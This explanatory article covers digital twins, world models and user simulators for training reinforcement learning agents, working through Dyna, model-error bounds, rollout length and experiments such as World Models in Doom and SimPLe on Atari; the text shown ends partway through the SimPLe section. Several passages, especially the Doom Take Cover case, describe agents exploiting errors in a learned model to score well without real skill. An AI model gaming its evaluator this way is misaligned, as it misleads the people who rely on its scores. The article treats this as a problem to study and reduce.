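# Digital twins of people and environments for training reinforcement learning agents

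## What digital twins of people and environments are, and how an agent learns inside one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, distinguish it from supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and from unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without answers. An agent needs a great many trials to learn. When each one involves a real robot, road or customer, it takes time and money, and some trials do damage. Engineers therefore build a computer model of the surroundings for the agent to practise in. A model of a particular real thing or person is often called a digital twin,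 though some people use the term more strictly than others.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a program handles restaurant bookings by chat and has to learn the job from conversations. The state at each turn is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as what the customer has asked for, which tables are free and how much patience the customer has left. The program receives only part of the state, called its observation, and then takes an action, which here is a message. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and learning means changing that rule.

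After each action the assistant receives a reward. Suppose the designers charge it 1 point for every message, so that it does not dawdle, and pay 20 points for the message that completes a booking. A single reward is a poor guide, because a useful question about the date costs a point now and pays off three messages later. So the agent aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

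G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the return is about 9.7 for a booking on the fifth message, about 2.9 for a booking on the ninth, and about −4.1 if the customer leaves after five messages without a table.

The remaining component is the transition function, which takes the present situation and the agent's action and gives the next situation, usually as a set of probabilities. For a robot arm, this function mostly describes physics, but for the booking assistant it mostly describes how the customer behaves, such as whether they answer an offer of a table at half past nine with a yes, a complaint or silence. Replacing live conversations with simulated ones therefore requires modeling people.

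Most of a person's state is also hidden from the agent. In the 1990 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber dealt with agents that cannot work out the best next action from their current input alone, and called their interface with the environment non-Markovian. For example, if a customer wrote "we have a pram" six messages ago and now writes "yes, fine", the assistant cannot choose the best reply from the latest message alone. It needs a memory, and so does any model of the customer.

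### Twins in the strict sense and in the loose sense

In engineering, a digital twin is a high-fidelity, real-time replica of a physical asset, as Liu and David (2026) describe it in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*. They emphasize the two-way coupling between the replica and the original, in which sensor data from the original keep the model current and the model helps to control the original. For example, a model of a building is a digital twin if it tracks the temperature of the rooms and helps to adjust it. A plain feedback controller, such as a thermostat, is not a digital twin because it acts on the building without a model that mirrors it.

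*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) uses a finer scale with three levels. A digital model has no automatic link to its original, a digital shadow receives data from the original but sends nothing back, and a digital twin both receives and sends data. The survey applied this scale to 22 studies that trained AI systems with the help of twins, and counted 19 full twins. Reinforcement learning was the method in 18 of the 22. These figures are little evidence about how loosely others use the word, because the survey looked for studies about twins and excluded any in which the twin was absent or unclear. Half the studies concern communication networks, and another six concern robots or automated vehicles. None of the survey's six application areas is conversation with a person.

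In the loose sense, a digital twin is any computational counterpart of a particular thing or person, whether or not it still receives data from the original. This sense fits most work on learned stand-ins, though critics regard the usage as largely marketing. The work mainly produces world models and user simulators. A world model learns to predict the next observation, and often the reward, given the agent's action. A user simulator is a program or learned model that produces the human side of an interaction.

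Typically a developer collects recordings, trains such a model on them and then freezes it. On the scale above, the result is a digital model, and most learned models in this literature are twins only in a loose sense. A fine-tuned simulator, made by training a language model on what real users wrote, is at least modelled on particular people. A role-playing simulator, which is a general language model instructed to act as a user, may contain nothing from this restaurant's customers, so it is hardly their twin even in the loose sense. A strict twin of a customer would have to take in that customer's behaviour as it happens, for months, and few people supply a restaurant with enough data for that.

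This scarcity is one reason to model a population instead. A twin of one individual predicts what a particular regular customer will write next, while a population model generates what someone contacting the restaurant on a Friday might write, ideally a different person each time. The two need different tests, because a population model can have the right mix of customers and still be wrong about every regular. The mix is what matters for an assistant that serves strangers, and a simulator that always produced the average customer would train it on someone unlike any real customer. Liu and David mention a recommender system, Sim2Rec, that addresses this problem by using several simulators, each generating different patterns of user behaviour. The policy learns to recognise which pattern it is facing.

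It also matters whether the model is separate from the agent or part of it. An external simulator is a separate program in which many agents can practise, and it changes only when its makers change it. An agent can also hold its own model and correct it after every real conversation. Schmidhuber considered a related choice, whether to train the model before the controller, the network that learns to act, or alongside it. In his "sequential" version, the model first learns to predict the environment from randomly chosen interactions, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. He wrote that this fails as soon as the environment changes significantly. In his "parallel" version, both networks learn at once, so the model concentrates on situations that the controller actually meets and can follow changes in the environment. This version is unstable, however, because when the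 controller moves into new situations, the model can overwrite what it had learned about earlier ones.

### What the live person was there for

During live training, people may do three separate jobs, and a different kind of model replaces each.

A user simulator stands in for the customer, producing the questions, changes of mind and silences that the agent must respond to. One way to build it is behavioural cloning, which means training a model on recordings of people to predict a person's next action. In robotics this method is usually used to train the agent itself to copy an expert, but here it produces a simulated customer for the agent to practise with. Fine-tuning a language model on customers' messages is a form of behavioural cloning in which the actions are words.

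Training also requires a way to score the agent's behaviour. The 20 points for a booking come from a fixed rule that doesn't account for whether the assistant was rude. The restaurant could ask customers to rate each conversation and use the ratings as reward, but customers would eventually tire of being asked. A reward model, a learned model that predicts how a person would rate the agent's behaviour, replaces those ratings. It can be wrong even when the user simulator is right. For example, the simulator may correctly predict that a customer will accept the table by the kitchen door, but the reward model may give a high score for satisfaction when the customer was only resigned to it.

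A member of staff can supervise the assistant and step in before it books one table twice. Simulation removes part of this need, since a double booking in a simulated restaurant affects no real customers. The need returns once the agent deals with real customers. A model that predicts when the supervisor would intervene, or a check that blocks certain actions, can then take over the supervision. Liu and David found one study among their 22 in which a digital twin acted as this kind of check between the agent and the real system. Their later chapter cites a robot policy, trained in a simulated kitchen, with an error detector that stops it in unfamiliar states.

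In the older literature, a single world model predicts both the next state and the reward, so it covers both behaviour and judgement. For people, the two are modelled separately, because models learn behaviour from transcripts and judgement from ratings.

### The Dyna loop

An agent that has both a model and access to the real thing can learn from the two in alternation. The classic scheme is Dyna, which Richard Sutton worked out at GTE Laboratories around 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, uses a policy, a world model and an evaluation function e, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. Ideally the value of a state x satisfies

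e(x) = max over actions a of E{ r + γe(y) | x, a },

where r is the immediate reward, y the next state and E the expected value. Sutton put the equals sign in quotation marks, because the equation is a condition to work towards and at the start of learning it does not hold.

In the booking example, one real step of the loop starts in state x, where the customer has given a name and a number of guests but no date. The policy picks the action of asking for the date. The customer answers, which produces the new state y and a reward of −1. Three updates follow. The world model learns that this action in state x led to y and a reward of −1. The evaluation function moves e(x) towards r + γe(y). If e(x) was 4, e(y) was 8 and γ is 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 and the error is 2.2. Because the error is positive, the policy becomes more likely to ask for the date in state x, whereas a negative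 error would make it less likely.

Next, in the simulated part, the program picks a state, not necessarily the current one, lets the policy choose an action, and gets the next state and the reward from the world model. It updates the evaluation function and the policy by the same rules as before, but leaves the world model unchanged, since the model's own output contains no new information about the world. The program does this k times for every real step. A rollout is a sequence of steps produced by running a policy, in a model or in the real environment; those in Sutton's simulated part are one step long. The 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* stresses that no planning takes place between perception and action, so the customer does not wait while the assistant practices.

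Sutton tested the scheme on a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and averaged 100 runs for each value of k. With k = 0, which is ordinary trial and error, the agent's path to the goal grew shorter over repeated trips. The path shortened much faster with k = 10, and with k = 100 the agent generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without a model, the agent learns only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and one more move on each further trip. With a model, simulated steps spread the value of the goal backwards through the maze during the second trip. A model could similarly help a booking assistant whose only large reward comes with the last message. Deep Dyna-Q, a later system, uses a learned model of a user instead of a maze.

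The test was very easy. As Sutton acknowledged, the "real" world was itself a small program, the agent always knew exactly where it was, and the model was a table with room for every square. In two more instructive experiments, he set k to 10 and changed the maze after the agent had learned it. In one, he closed the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The version of Dyna from the first test earned almost no reward from then on, while two versions built on a different learning rule, Q-learning, found the detour after about 800 steps. In the other, he left the known route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the version with an exploration bonus of ε√n found it, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in that state in the real maze and ε sets the size of the bonus.

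The agent discovers only one of these two kinds of error by acting on its model. If the model predicts an open path where there is now a wall, the agent walks into the wall and gets the data to correct the model. But when a shortcut is missing from the model, the agent never tries it, so it never gets the data that would reveal the error. Similarly, an assistant whose model predicts that customers always refuse the waiting list will not offer it, and will not find out that they have started to accept. Schmidhuber described the same problem and called it deadlock. The exploration bonus solves this problem, but it made Sutton's agent earn slightly less than it could have while the maze stayed the same.

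Schmidhuber's model is a neural network that predicts all the agent's inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carry the reward. Sutton's agent only samples its model, as it would sample the world, but Schmidhuber's program works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in the controller would change the predicted pain. The results were modest. In one task, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without any information about speeds. At first it failed after about 25 time steps. Within a few hundred trials it sometimes lasted more than 1,000, but it never balanced the pole indefinitely. The best of these runs used the exact equations of the cart and pole instead of a learned model.

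*World Models* (2018) distilled ideas from this line of papers, which ran from 1990 to 2015. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber reported training an agent entirely inside an environment generated by its own world model, then transferring its policy to the actual environment.

### Scarce and correct, or plentiful and biased

Dyna's number k sets how much simulated experience the agent learns from for each piece of real experience. Real experience is correct by definition, but there is little of it. If half of 200 real conversations end in a booking, the assistant's true success rate could still be about 7 percentage points higher or lower. A million simulated conversations reduce that margin to a tenth of a point. But if the simulated customers accept a late table 20 percentage points more often than real ones do, the estimate will be precise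 but wrong, and running more simulated conversations will not correct it.

Learning makes the error worse, because the agent searches for whatever brings a high return. With those customers, it will learn to offer late tables to everybody. This is called model exploitation, where the policy scores well in the model by using the model's errors and so does worse in reality. The difference between results in simulation and results with the real system or real people is called the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David attribute it to idealised assumptions, which for machines leave out friction or sensor delays, and to simulated data that are cleaner than real data and contain too few rare events. A simulated chat might similarly leave out typing errors, sarcasm and customers who stop replying. Such faults are hard to check for. Liu and David note in the same chapter that no standard benchmark exists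 for whether synthetic data are representative, and that simulated and real data can have similar summary statistics but different distributions. For example, simulated customers might match real ones in average message length and share of bookings but still give in too easily when the assistant pushes.

Taking more simulated steps per real step therefore helps only up to a point. That point depends on how wrong the model is and how many steps in a row the agent takes inside it, because each mistaken prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Error bounds quantify this dependence.

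## Theory: how errors in a model limit what an agent can learn from it

Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes over a rollout. For example, if a simulated customer fails to mention a pram, the agent doesn't ask about space for it, and within a few messages they are having a conversation that the real customer would not have had.

### How small errors grow

A short proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) limits how fast the gap can widen. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most ε at any single step, and one step of the true environment can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. After the first step the error is at most ε. At the next step the environment multiplies that error by up to L, and the model adds a fresh ε of its own. After k steps,

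error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The limit on total error depends mostly on L. With ε at 0.02 and 50 steps, L = 1 allows a total error of 1.0, which is fifty times the one-step error, and L = 1.1 allows about 23. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.2, however long the rollout, because each step shrinks the existing error by at least 10%. A pole balanced on end behaves like the L = 1.1 case, and a pendulum coming to rest behaves like the L = 0.9 case. The proof assumes that the actions are fixed in advance, and this assumption matters a good deal.

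Distance between states makes sense for the position of a robot arm, but it makes less sense for a customer who may reply in many ways. For customers, the usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. If customers can only accept or decline a late table, and 60% of real customers and 62% of simulated ones accept, the distance is 0.02.

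Errors of this kind also add up, but only to a limit. A lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the distance between the two distributions after H steps is at most H times the one-step error, and never more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the distributions instead. If the one-step error is ε, at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap remains after each step. With an error of 0.02, at least 36% therefore remains after 50 steps, whereas simply adding the errors would not guarantee any overlap.

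### Why the agent finds the errors

The analysis so far assumes a fixed policy. Selecting a policy by its score in the model can inflate that score, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose 100 candidate policies are equally good in reality, and the model misjudges the success rate of each by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The candidate with the highest score will look roughly 12 points better than it is, because it is the one the model overestimates most. A learning algorithm compares far more than 100 candidates and steers its search toward those that score well in the model, so the inflation can be larger.

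A good average score on test data does little to protect an agent from a model's errors. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one-step predictions can look accurate on average while rollouts distort value estimates enough for the policy to exploit the model's flaws. The average mostly reflects common situations, and a policy can leave these during training, as agents trained inside a learned game have done.

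### A bound on the damage

How far can the real return fall short of the return in the model? Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved the following limit as their Theorem 4.1:

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ]

Here π is the new policy, η[π] is its expected return in the real environment, and η̂[π] is its expected return in the model. The largest possible reward is r_max, and γ is the discount factor. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution of outcomes and the real one, averaged over the states visited by the old policy that collected the data, at the time step where this average is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the old one. If training raises the return in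 the model by more than the penalty in square brackets, the real return must also rise.

With a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.9, a model error of 0.02 and a policy shift of 0.05, the first term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 21.6 and the second is 4 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 2, for a total penalty of 23.6. The largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. With no policy shift, the penalty drops to 3.6 and the bound gives a real guarantee, but only for an agent whose policy has not changed through learning.

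Most of the penalty comes from the policy shift. Even a model with no error on the old policy's data would leave a penalty of 20, because the assumptions do not limit how wrong the model may be in states that the old policy never reached. The square in the first term comes from the drift. By step t, the simulated and real situations may differ by t times the one-step error, and the discounted sum of those differences grows with the square of 1 / (1 − γ). The value of 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 in the example. With γ at 0.99 it is 100, and the penalty without any policy shift becomes 396, compared with a maximum return of 100.

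A penalty larger than the maximum return is too pessimistic, and Lobel and Parr worked out how much of the pessimism is avoidable. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, Janner and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 3.6, the classic simulation lemma gives 1.8, and Lobel and Parr's bound is about 1.53. Their bound requires the error limit to hold in every state, which is a stricter condition than that of Janner and colleagues. Under that condition no tighter bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches theirs exactly. In that case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model has a 2% chance per step of entering a state that gives no reward. This lowers the return in the model as much as reducing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.882 would.

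Their correction is of limited help over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the same 2% error can still remove 66 of the 100 points. Loose arithmetic explains part of the problem, but a small one-step error can still ruin a long-range estimate. Lobel and Parr also consider an agent that trains until its policy is optimal in the model. In reality, that policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the error in value, or about 3 points out of 10 in the shorter example.

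### Short rollouts from real states

Theorem 4.1 concerns an agent that plays out whole episodes inside the model. Janner and colleagues propose branched rollouts instead, which start from a state recorded in real experience and run the current policy in the model for k steps. Sutton's Dyna is the case where k is 1. Branched rollouts replace a few long runs with many short ones, so every simulated state is at most k predictions away from a real one.

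For this scheme the second bound, Theorem 4.2, sets the penalty at

2r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ].

The first two terms shrink as k grows. They reflect the staleness of the real states, which come from the old policy, and a longer simulated run follows the new policy for longer. The last term grows with k because the model's errors accumulate. Increasing k by one removes γ^k ε_π from the bracket and adds ε_m + 2ε_π, each divided by 1 − γ, so the increase is always at least twice the decrease. Taken literally, the bound is therefore best at k = 0, when the agent does not use the model, and not at some intermediate k.

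The 2ε_π in the last term causes this. It is a worst-case estimate of how much worse the model might become once the policy changes, and it ignores any ability of the model to generalise. To measure that ability, Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each later policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

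They then replaced the worst case with an estimate of ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the current policy visits:

ε_m′ ≈ ε_m + ε_π × (measured rise in error per unit of policy shift).

In the resulting third bound, an extra step still reduces the error by γ^k ε_π but now adds only ε_m′. Lengthening the rollout therefore lowers the bound as long as γ^k ε_π exceeds ε_m′. If the measured rise is 0.2, ε_m′ is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.03, and with the other numbers as before, the best length is five steps.

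| Rollout length k | Penalty, worst-case generalisation | Penalty, ε_m′ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 9.5 |

Even at its smallest, the penalty is 8.9 points out of a possible 10. The third bound thus explains why a short rollout can be better than none, but it is much too weak to certify a policy or to choose k in practice. If the model's error on the new policy is larger than the policy shift, this bound also gives the smallest penalty at k = 0.

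### What happened when Janner and colleagues varied the length

Their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), starts 400 short rollouts for every real step. It takes each prediction from one of seven neural networks, picked at random, so that a policy cannot exploit the errors of a single network for long. They tested it on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic, a strong method without a model, did after 3 million. MBPO itself uses soft actor-critic to update its policy. To check whether the extra updates alone explained the gain, Janner and colleagues gave plain soft actor-critic equally many updates per real step on Hopper, a one-legged robot. This made it learn only marginally faster.

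They also used Hopper to test rollout length. The best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps as the model improved. Using one-step rollouts throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

The same experiments showed little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Janner and colleagues attribute this to the short rollouts, which give a policy few chances to exploit the model's errors. The result is encouraging for smooth mechanical tasks where the model is continually corrected with new data. But the "real" environment was a program, as in Sutton's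 maze, and the experiments involved no people.

### When long rollouts do less harm

In one test, Janner and colleagues recorded 450 steps of hopping and replayed the same actions in the model 1,000 times. The simulated movement gradually lost its rhythm, and the runs spread further apart. Yet when the policy chose the actions in the model, its returns stayed close to the real ones.

In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to whether the policy can react. A blind policy follows a fixed list of actions, like the one in the proof with L, while an informed policy sees each simulated state and responds to it. If the simulated pole leans a little too far left, an informed policy pushes it back, which also removes part of the error.

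Their test task was balancing a pole on a cart. They trained small networks on 20,000 steps from a random policy, which dropped the pole after 22 steps on average, and saved versions of the model at several stages of training. In blind rollouts, every version drifted from the true path, including the fully trained one. In informed rollouts, only the crudest version, saved after a single pass through the data, strayed far. They then estimated returns from rollouts of 1,000 steps, with a typical error of 3.9 on a scale with a maximum near 100. A standard method that learns values from the recorded data without a model had a typical error of 26.1. Using the rollouts inside a learning algorithm raised the share of training iterations with a perfect policy from 3.8% to 23.3%.

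This shows that error need not explode in a long rollout. It does not show that long rollouts are safe in general, because good behaviour in a balancing task consists of cancelling deviations. By contrast, if a simulated customer asks for a terrace table when the real customer wanted to sit inside, a booking assistant can respond sensibly without making the simulated customer any more like the real one.

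Long rollouts also reduce the agent's reliance on its learned value function, an advantage that the bounds leave out. After k simulated steps, the agent usually uses this function to estimate the rest of the return, and the function has errors too. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate carries 95% of its full weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new experience to correct inflated values. Most methods for this setting penalise actions that the recordings do not contain. Ni and colleagues found that without such a penalty, short rollouts failed because the agents severely overestimated values.

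Their algorithm routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead. It trains several models and ends a rollout when their predictions disagree too much, so rollouts run longer in situations the models have learned well. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new best results on 7. It outperformed them mainly on poor-quality recordings, where staying close to the recorded behaviour means copying its mistakes. These results don't contradict the failures at 200 and 500 steps on Hopper, because those experiments used fixed rollout lengths and could correct the value function with fresh real data.

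Another approach changes the model instead of the rollout. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions, so that it need not take its own output as input at every step. In experiments in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), returns stayed high up to 31 steps with models that generate an entire sequence at once, but deteriorated with one-step models. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared models that take 1, 5, 10 or 25 actions at a time. Larger chunks reduced the prediction error throughout, but chunks of 25 did not produce better policies, because learning to choose 25 actions together is much harder.

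The best rollout length depends on the quality of the model, the value function and the policy, so it should change during training. In *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022) trained a second agent to adjust it. On the MountainCar task, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, the average score was −188.9 without a model, −166.0 with rollouts fixed at 16 steps and −160.0 with the learned schedule. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the same three scores were −151.3, −142.8 and −130.7. Training the second agent took 2,000 complete training runs in simulation, which is a lot of computation for tuning one parameter.

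On both tasks, schedules that shortened the rollouts towards the end generally did better, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that simulated data lose value as real data accumulate. Their table supports this only weakly. Among the simple schedules, lengthening the rollouts and then shortening them did best, but only shortening them beat only lengthening them on one task and lost on the other, and the differences were close to the margin of error.

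### When part of the environment is a person

For an agent that talks to people, most of the transition function is somebody else's behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, extended the analysis to settings where the agent learns one model of the environment's dynamics and a separate model of each other actor. They call the other actors opponents even when everyone cooperates. With one other actor, and with returns on the same scale as in Theorem 4.1, the penalty is

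2r_max [ γ(ε_m + 2ε_π + 2ε_h + ε_u) / (1 − γ)² + (2ε_π + 2ε_h + ε_u) / (1 − γ) ].

The new symbols are ε_u, the error in the model of the other actor, and ε_h, how far the other actor's real behaviour has shifted since the data were collected. If both are zero, the formula reduces to Theorem 4.1. The penalties from the separate errors add up. In the earlier example without policy shift, a model error of 0.02 gave a penalty of 3.6 points. An error of 0.05 in the user model adds another 10, and the total penalty again exceeds the maximum return. In a restaurant chat, ε_m covers little more than errors about which tables are free, so nearly all the risk comes from ε_u.

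A change of 0.05 in the person's own behaviour adds 20 points, twice as much as an equal error in the user model and as much as an equal shift in the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues treat ε_h as a given number, but with people it partly depends on the agent. If training produces an assistant that offers a free dessert to anyone who hesitates, regular customers will soon learn to hesitate, and recordings made before the offer won't contain that behaviour. In principle, one can define the state to include everything customers know about the assistant, so that their rule for responding never changes, but the recordings would still contain no customers who know about the desserts. Recording new conversations after each change of policy reduces the problem, provided that people have had time to adapt before the recording starts.

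Zhang and colleagues also derived a training method from their bound. It uses each actor's model for a number of steps inversely proportional to that model's error, and queries the real actor for the remaining steps. If the best model has an error of 0.02 and another has 0.08, an 8-step rollout uses the first for all 8 steps and the second for only 2. In a cooperative navigation task, this method kept the compounding error lower than using the models for every step, and it needed fewer exchanges between the agents than querying the real actors at every step. The real actors in that task were programs, which can be queried about any simulated state. Restaurant customers would have to say what they would write in a hypothetical conversation, and their answers might differ from what they would really do.

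### How much weight a biased simulator deserves

A simpler calculation shows how a simulator's value depends on the amount of real data. It applies to estimating the success rate of one fixed policy and is not a theorem about policy learning.

Suppose an assistant has held n real conversations. The observed success rate is right on average, and its variance is v/n, where v is the variance of a single outcome. The simulator can run as often as anyone likes, so its estimate has no random error, but it is off by a bias b. Give the simulator a weight w and the real data a weight 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

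w²b² + (1 − w)²v/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wb² = (1 − w)v/n, and hence

w = (v/n) / (b² + v/n).

For a success rate near one half, v is 0.25. If the bias is 10 percentage points, b is 0.10. After 25 real conversations, v/n equals b², so the simulator should get a weight of 0.5. After 400, its weight should be about 0.06.

With the best weight, the squared error is 1 / (1/b² + n/v). The simulator adds 1/b² to the denominator, as much as v/b² real conversations would, which is 25 with these numbers. An unlimited supply of simulated conversations is therefore as useful as 25 more real ones, whether the restaurant already has 25 real conversations or 400. Cutting the bias to 2 points would raise the figure to 625, so improving the simulator helps far more than running it longer.

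Using the formula requires knowing the size of b, which also has to be estimated from real conversations. (If the restaurant knew the sign of the bias too, it could subtract it.) Policy learning also breaks the assumption that b stays fixed, because training favours policies that the simulator overrates and so tends to increase the bias. However, a simulator that overrates every policy by the same 10 points would still rank them correctly, which is enough for a learner that only needs the ranking. The useful mixture of real and simulated dialogue for training has to be found by experiment, and researchers have tested different ratios directly.

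### The numbers that the theory takes for granted

Every bound above takes an error such as ε_m or ε_u as given and describes its consequences. The bounds don't provide the size of these errors for a given simulator, which is harder to estimate than it may seem.

Developers often train models to minimise something other than total variation distance. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) uses this to explain why learned models have a bad reputation for compounding error in practice, although in theory they compare well with methods that use no model. Many learned models output a single predicted state and train on squared error, which need not make the total variation distance small. Suppose half of all customers ask for a table at seven and half at nine. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is eight o'clock,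 which is always within an hour of the time requested. But no customer ever asks for eight, so the prediction's total variation distance from the truth is 1, the maximum. Jiang adds that squared error is adequate when similar states have similar values, as in many mechanical control problems. Conversation may not meet this condition, since "I can come" and "I can't come" are almost the same string of characters but can have very different values.

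Language models that imitate users avoid this fault because they learn probabilities for a range of replies. Their error is still hard to measure, because the loss on unseen transcripts combines the model's own error with the natural unpredictability of customers, and nobody knows how much comes from each. The model's share of the loss would also have to be very small. The standard inequality linking this loss to total variation, which Jiang also uses, guarantees a distance of at most 0.02 only if that share stays below 0.0008 per message (in natural-log units).

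Total variation can also exaggerate the harm done by a model's errors. A simulated customer who always writes "sure" where real ones write "yes, fine" has a large error by this measure but might still train a good assistant. The exact form of the simulation lemma, which Jiang states before simplifying it, weights each wrong prediction by how much it changes the expected return, so an error about whether a customer accepts the table counts far more than one about wording. But the weights depend on the policy, and the formula averages over the situations that arise when that policy runs in the real environment, so measuring the error properly requires running the policy there.

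## Experiments with learned environments in games, control tasks and text

Much of the evidence on learned environments comes from video games, where the original game serves as the real environment. Games suit these experiments because they are computer programs, so running a policy in them takes few resources. Researchers can count every step taken in the original game, train a policy inside a learned copy, and then test that policy a thousand times in the original.

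### A shooting game learned from random play

Ha and Schmidhuber used a level called Take Cover from a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the level.

The training data came from 10,000 recorded games of random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, based on the current numbers and the agent's action. Together the two networks made a playable copy of the level that contained none of the game's code. The controller, which chose the moves, had 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.7 million in the predicting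 network. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the controller inside the copy and bred new ones from those that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some simulated games and made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements do not work in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The controller had steered the model into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

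Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the copy more random. The predicting network produces a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw from it is. At a low temperature the copy nearly always continues in the most likely way, and raising the temperature makes unlikely events more frequent. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

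| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

*World Models* explains that at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned copy of the game never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the network cannot jump from the ordinary course of events to one where a fireball appears. The controller therefore gets a nearly perfect score in the copy without learning to dodge. In the real game, it scores slightly below the 210 that random moves get, while the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820.

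Each increase in temperature from 0.10 to 1.15 lowered the score in the model and raised the score in the real game. Choosing the temperature with the best score in the model would therefore have selected the worst policy in the table. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, where fireballs flew more erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At 1.30, the model became too hard to learn from, although the resulting policy was more consistent from game to game.

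The controller trained entirely inside the copy, but choosing the temperature of 1.15 required tests in the real game, which are easy to run in Doom. The policy transferred even though the copy could not keep the number of monsters right.

The same pair of networks also helped in a car racing game, where Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in the game itself rather than in the learned model. With only the compressed frame as input, the controller scored 632 on average. When it also received the predicting network's memory, it scored 906, enough to solve the task. By learning to predict the road, the network had formed a useful summary of the situation, including where the car was heading.

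### Atari with under two hours of real play

Random play in Take Cover shows nearly everything that can happen there. In a harder game, random moves rarely get past the opening, so a model trained on them cannot accurately predict later stages. SimPLe, the system introduced in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), addresses this by collecting data in rounds. It first trains a world model on 6,400 real steps of random play. It then trains the policy inside the model, plays the improved policy for another 6,400 real steps, adds these to the recordings, and repeats the cycle.

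SimPLe's world model received the last four frames and the agent's action, and predicted the next frame and the reward. After 15 rounds, SimPLe had used 102,400 real steps, equivalent to 114 minutes of play, and 15.2 million simulated steps, or almost 150 for each real one.

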